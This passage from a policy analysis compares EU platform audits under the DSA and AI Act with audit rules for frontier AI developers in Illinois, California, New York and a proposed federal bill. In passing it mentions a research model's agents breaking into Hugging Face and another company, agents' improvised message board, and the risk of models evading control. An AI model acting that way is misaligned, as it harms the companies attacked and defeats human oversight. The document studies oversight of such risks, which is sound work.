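- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise from the model's development.
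- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before that date. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that the Commission began questioning developers about their security procedures at the end of August.

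Article 92 also lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand access through the developer's API or ask for the source code. It can use this power when documents don't show whether a company complied, or to investigate systemic risks as the AI Act defines them, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The law sets no schedule for these tests, but they can be far more intrusive than a DSA audit.

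The AI Act covers much of what a platform audit of ChatGPT would miss, but it may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. One of the Act's recitals excludes models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion covered the research model behind most of the July break-in at Hugging Face, at least until its agents attacked another company.

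### Outside tests under the Code of Practice

Developers can show they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and, for every new model, a report to the AI Office on its risks and safeguards.

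Every signatory must examine the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and must also look for other risks. The Next Web is probably too categorical in concluding that a teenager's dependency on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, since the law's definition includes harm to public health and fundamental rights. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people can become attached to much simpler chatbots, so a company could defend leaving dependency out.

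The chapter's rule on outside testing comes closest to an audit. In addition to its own tests, the developer must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with adequate access, information and time. There are two exceptions:

- **A similarly safe model.** The developer may skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. This saves effort on small updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself.
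- **No evaluator found.** The developer may proceed if it searched early and still could not appoint anyone suitable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can do this work. A developer that announces a short deadline and a low fee might receive no suitable offers. It has to justify in its report to the AI Office why it has no outside evaluator, so the Office can object, but the public may never see the explanation.

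The external evaluators test the model but are not asked to check whether managers followed the framework. The company assesses that itself at least every 12 months after releasing a model and sends its assessment to the AI Office. The Code also mentions outside assurance about the company's risk management, but only "as appropriate". Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

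Neither Article 55 nor Article 92 nor the Code requires an outsider to examine the developer every year, judge its compliance with each duty and publish an opinion. A company could therefore fulfil all its commitments without an independent examiner's conclusions being made public.

### The two regimes compared

| Feature | DSA | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
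| What the law covers | ChatGPT as a search engine, perhaps with its chat function | The models, including risks from their development |
| Typical risks | Illegal content, elections, minors, well-being | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| Regular outside check | An auditor judges every applicable duty | Evaluators test the model for each risk, with two exceptions |
| Timing | At least once a year | Mainly before release; yearly self-assessment of the framework |
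| Result | A graded conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion | Test results and reports, without a grade |
| Published | Audit report, risk assessment and the company's reply | Summaries, where necessary |
| Answer to outside criticism | The company must explain every refusal | No general duty to answer in public |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |

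The AI Act is the better tool for finding out what a model can do before people use it, but the DSA gives the public more information about whether the company met its duties. A weakness of the DSA is that an auditor may judge the paperwork without testing the model. The Code also leaves a gap, because an outside evaluator may test the model but not learn how the company used the results.

### What the Commission could change without a new law

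The Commission could improve both regimes without a new law. The quickest step would be to publish its decision on ChatGPT and state which conversations count. It could also issue guidelines on chatbots under Article 35 of the DSA, which would give OpenAI and its auditor the same starting point for assessing dependency or wrong election information.

A change to the audit regulation would take longer. The Commission adopted the regulation under Article 37(7) of the DSA, so it can amend the text unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. An amendment could require direct tests of every designated service built on a language model, whether or not the auditor has doubts, but it could not extend the audit to unreleased models, because the DSA applies only to services.

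On the AI Act's side, the Code is the easiest text to revise. A new version could:

- replace "as appropriate" with yearly outside assurance on whether the developer follows its framework;
- require companies to publish the external evaluators' main conclusions, with dangerous details removed;
- make a developer that cannot find an evaluator show what fee, access and time it offered;
- let an outsider confirm that a new model really is as safe as the earlier one.

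Signing is voluntary, however, and some companies might leave the Code if a revision is demanding. A developer outside the Code must still comply with Article 55, but it may show this by other adequate means. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU, though this might not remove that option.

The EU therefore needs new legislation to require a yearly audit of every frontier developer. Legislation is also needed to set binding rules on how developers choose and pay their auditors, require publication of the auditor's opinion, give legal protection to auditors who acted carefully, and bring dangerous internal models clearly within the law. Guidance would not be enough, because it can only explain existing duties.

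### Whether one company needs two audits

The best argument for adding an audit under the AI Act is that existing outside tests mostly don't examine how the company itself behaves. For example, an evaluator may report that a model can help with cyberattacks, and the developer may release the model a week later without reading the report. The AI Office could discover this, but it would need a reason to ask. A yearly auditor would routinely compare the dates of the report and the release. The auditor's published opinion would also help smaller companies that build products on these models and cannot inspect the developer themselves.

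The main objection to adding private audits is that the AI Office already receives the important documents and can test models, so the audits may add more paperwork than knowledge. The DSA's record partly supports this objection, since auditors withheld their verdicts on many of the most serious duties. A well-staffed public inspector might achieve more for the same money. But the AI Office's tests depend on its priorities and budget, and it doesn't have to examine every developer each year.

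The second objection is that the two audits would duplicate work. Two auditors would question the same OpenAI employees about who can stop a release and how the company tests its safeguards. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that the two laws' duties don't fully correspond and may conflict, so the company couldn't just give both auditors the same file.

Recital 118 of the AI Act gives a partial answer. When a company builds a model into a designated service, the DSA's risk rules already apply, so the corresponding duties under the AI Act should be presumed fulfilled. The presumption ends if the model shows significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. Help with biological weapons is very probably such a risk, at least when it goes beyond what ChatGPT tells its users. OpenAI could still use the recital to argue against a second examination of manipulation or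 public health risks.

For those subjects, the two audits could share evidence. If testers measured how strongly ChatGPT can change people's political opinions, the DSA auditor would need the result to judge whether OpenAI had dealt with the risk to elections. An AI Act auditor would use it to check whether the model had reached the level of persuasion at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. Both could rely on the same experiment, provided the model version, tools and filters tested were the ones each auditor has to judge. An auditor who reuses a test should say so and remain responsible for its own conclusion.

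Hiring one firm for both audits would save more time, but that firm would earn two fees from the same client and have more to lose by criticising it. A mistake in its tests would also affect both reports. Hiring two firms and giving both access to a common record of tests would be safer, if enough qualified firms exist. The law would then have to let them exchange confidential evidence, and OpenAI should not be able to decide which results one auditor passes to the other.

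## American frontier AI laws compared with the European platform audit

The EU would need new legislation to make every frontier developer undergo a yearly audit. Illinois already has such a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (usually called SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so for now only the wording of SB 315 can be compared with that of the DSA.

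OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. Daniel Didech, one of the bill's sponsors, compared it to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

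### Which developers and risks Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the AI Act's threshold. The audit duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, regardless of how many users they have.

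Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm reads the law as covering any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based.

The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

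- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out most of what a DSA auditor would examine in ChatGPT, such as wrong election dates or a teenager's dependency on the chatbot. A separate Illinois bill, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have also required large chatbot providers to publish child protection plans.

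But SB 315 covers models that only employees use, and the DSA does not. A developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of this risk, by default every three months. The law would therefore cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in if the model's training exceeded the computing threshold.

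### What the auditor judges

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The subjects include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer then applies, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the review of test results before a release.

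The mandatory audit covers the section of the law that contains these duties, so the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, reviewed it at least once a year, published a report with each new model and avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not directly cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistle-blowers, because they are in other sections.

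*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The DSA audits had a similar weakness, but a platform auditor can compare a lax benchmark with the wording of the law. An auditor in Illinois has much less basis for challenging a lax threshold. A developer can set a threshold that tolerates a good deal of help with biological weapons and still comply with the law, provided it states the threshold in its framework and applies it.

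The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law does not set a level of assurance, so an auditor could offer limited assurance, which the DSA rules out. The verdict depends on whether the developer has "substantially complied" and whether a deviation is "material", but the law does not define either term.

At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In Illinois, a developer's framework has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a good standard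 could become part of the audit that way, but the law does not make any particular standard compulsory.

A more demanding part of the audit requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to implement the rules. To do this properly, an auditor would have to find out whether the executive named in the framework has ever delayed a release or has the power to do so.

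### Choosing the auditor and giving it access

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law doesn't limit how many years the same firm can serve. The state doesn't approve the auditor or ask why a developer dismissed its auditor.

Illinois also does not explicitly ban auditors from consulting for the developers they audit. Accountants generally use "financial interest" to mean things like shares and loans, so a firm might be able to help write a developer's framework one year and audit it the next. The DSA temporarily bans such work. Illinois relies more on disclosure, requiring the auditor's report to describe any conflicts of interest and how the firm manages them.

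Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said at the December debate that the state's lawmakers were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. A small group of evaluators would instead have to learn to work to auditing standards. The field has roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

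The Illinois law gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Unlike the DSA, it does not mention access to staff, premises or test environments. An auditor could argue that a model is one of the "materials", but the developer could reply that the word covers only documents. The law also sets no deadline for providing the materials.

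The developer may impose security rules on the auditor, such as requiring documents to be read on its premises and limiting copying or note-taking. These rules are sensible for a file that explains how a model helped with a nerve agent, but for ordinary records they could make the audit hard to check. If an auditor samples 40 release decisions and isn't allowed to record which ones, nobody can later tell whether the sample was fair.

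### From the report to a penalty

The auditor states whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations and makes recommendations. The report must also describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, list the people involved and include the lead auditor's signature.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit; it only requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor. The duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no conduct to examine at first. The earliest useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

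The law's most serious defect is probably its treatment of secrets. A developer may redact its published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The reasons for redaction are strongest for the most dangerous findings. The developer sends the same redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for access to the report, they still receive it "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have some. As written, though, the law gives officials no clear right to the complete text.

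A bad audit does not itself lead to a penalty, and the developer doesn't have to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its framework, skipping the audit or not publishing a required document. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private individuals cannot sue under the law.

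### Illinois and the DSA side by side

| Feature | Illinois SB 315 | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Mainly the developer's own framework | Duties in the law, with the company's benchmarks as a basis |
| Matters under investigation | No rule | No explicit rule; auditors often gave no conclusion |
| Choice of auditor | The developer chooses and pays | The platform chooses and pays |
| Other limits on the auditor | No financial interest in the client | No related services for 12 months either side; ten-year maximum |
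| Grading | A description of substantial compliance and material deviations | Three grades for each duty; one negative makes the overall opinion negative |
| Publication | Within 30 days | Within three months |
| Regulator's copy | Redacted | Complete |
| Reply to recommendations | Not required | Within one month, with reasons for any refusal |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 6% of worldwide turnover |

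The word "substantially" avoids the DSA's problem of giving almost every company the same negative grade. A developer that published one summary two days late could still have substantially complied. But the auditor, whom the developer can replace, decides which lapses are minor, and two audit firms could judge the same lapse differently. The auditor also doesn't have to give a separate conclusion on each duty. Without those conclusions, researchers could not count failures by duty the way Zornetta and KPMG did for the platforms.

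The Illinois law does not address whether an auditor may withhold its verdict while the attorney general investigates. Audit firms that withheld verdicts during investigations under the DSA may well do the same in Illinois, but they would have a weaker legal basis. The report must describe whether the developer substantially complied, and Illinois has no counterpart to the European clause that lets an auditor explain why it reached no conclusion. A report without a verdict would arguably not meet the law's requirements.

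### One broken promise under both laws

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework to finish testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. In March 2028 it releases a model three weeks before the tests end. The results turn out to be reassuring. Some months later, an auditor compares the release date with the date the tests ended.

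In Illinois the breach is easy to establish, because the law requires the developer to follow its framework. The auditor still has to decide whether one late test is a "material deviation". If it is, the report must explain the deviation and the reasons for it. The developer publishes the redacted report within 30 days and can ignore the recommendation to block releases until the tests are complete. The attorney general may sue for up to $1 million, which this company earns in about 26 minutes. If the company had released four models this way and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million: $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three.

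The developer could also avoid the breach by changing the framework on the day of the release to let the tests finish up to a month later. The law gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so the public might not learn about the new rule until the model had been in use for weeks. An auditor would need dated internal records to tell a real change of policy from one written later to excuse the delay.

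Under the DSA, the auditor would look at the case only if the model were part of a designated service, such as ChatGPT. Even then, the company would not automatically have broken the law by breaking its framework. To find a violation, the auditor would have to conclude that the late tests made the company's measures against systemic risk less than "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The first-round audits suggest that many auditors would hesitate to do so, especially since the test results were reassuring, and would choose "positive with comments". If the Commission were already investigating the company's safeguards, the auditor might not give a conclusion.

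If the auditor gives a negative conclusion, the company has to respond publicly to the recommendation, which it could ignore in Illinois. The Commission could fine this developer up to 6% of its turnover, or $1.2 billion, although the cases against X and Temu suggest that a decision could take years.

### California and New York stop short of an audit

Illinois, California and New York use the same basic model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have essentially the same definitions and thresholds as the Illinois law, and all three laws rely on a published framework and reports about new models and serious incidents. In the two earlier laws, developers write these documents themselves, and Illinois added a step that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes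 as independent verification.

California requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none. New York's amended law follows the same approach.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that New York initially passed a similar audit requirement, and MultiState reports that advocates sought audits in both states but neither law kept them. All three states let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only Illinois requires that rule to include independent audits.

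A year later, California returned to outside review with two bills that became law on 9 September 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) record. SB 813 changed a great deal before then. An earlier version, analysed in Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, but it would also have rewarded them for finding the most lenient certifier, to the detriment of anyone the model later harmed.

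By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials to write voluntary safety standards, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The enacted law is titled "Independent verification organizations". McNerney's office has described such organisations as part of a voluntary framework, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The description does not mention immunity.

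AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* summarises the bill's 2025 form, which defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to perform. If the final law kept this definition, it would not cover a voluntary assessment under SB 813, and SB 53 requires no audit that would qualify. California would then have a register ready for a future audit law. Before that, the register could still be useful, for example by helping developers find an auditor for Illinois.

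Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both bills and called them complementary. Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents software companies, opposed SB 813.

### Promises made in September 2026

Two voluntary commitments go beyond what California and New York require. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

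On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and in October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Neither the accord nor the appointment lets a court order an audit.

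Embedded evaluators could see things that a yearly auditor misses. For example, an evaluator working at OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard about the agents' improvised message board and warned others. But an evaluator who depends on the staff's daily cooperation may find it harder to write a critical report.

Illinois law could give the promises some legal force. From 2028, a large developer that commits in its framework to using embedded evaluators or an external auditor must keep that commitment or risk a penalty. The law also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have embedded evaluators would probably violate that prohibition.

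### The federal bill and the threat of pre-emption

Federal law takes priority over state law, so Congress could replace the state audits with a federal one or remove them without a replacement. This is called pre-emption. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Its immediate predecessor, a draft published in June, already built on the Illinois audit requirement, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out.

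The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of outside review. Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation. A new official in the Commerce Department would license these organisations, which could see unredacted records at any time. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model.

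The bill addresses several weaknesses of the Illinois law. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not decide alone what to promise. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a court counted each day, the three-week delay in the example could lead to a penalty of $21 million. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry, although each developer would still hire its own verifier.

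The standard for the continuing assessment is less convincing. The verifier would judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That means comparing, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic, which is much harder than the judgements the DSA's auditors avoided.

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on frontier AI auditing, praised the bill for its "strong auditing provisions" and for pre-empting less state law than the June draft. The July version would still bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the bill targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

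That clause is now changing. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

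It may be hard to decide which law is "more protective". The federal bill from July covers developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in development spending would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that trained a frontier model but spent only $800 million over three years would need one only in Illinois.

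The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already pre-empts some of them. As of 29 November 2026, none of these efforts had produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled, so the case did not settle how far the federal government can limit state AI laws without new legislation.

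Political pressure can stop a state law before it reaches a court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. States have pushed back. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November the National Governors Association called for a national framework that leaves states room to protect consumers, workers and children, but wanted Washington to oversee risks of national and international scope. Those risks probably include catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the governors' position gives the Illinois audit less support than it appears to.

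Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a federal law that abolishes the state audits without replacing them less likely. Keith reports that neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. So developers have good reason to start looking for an auditor for 2028. If Congress does pass an equivalent audit requirement, Illinois can designate it as a substitute, and a developer that opts for the federal rules would not have to pay for a second audit.
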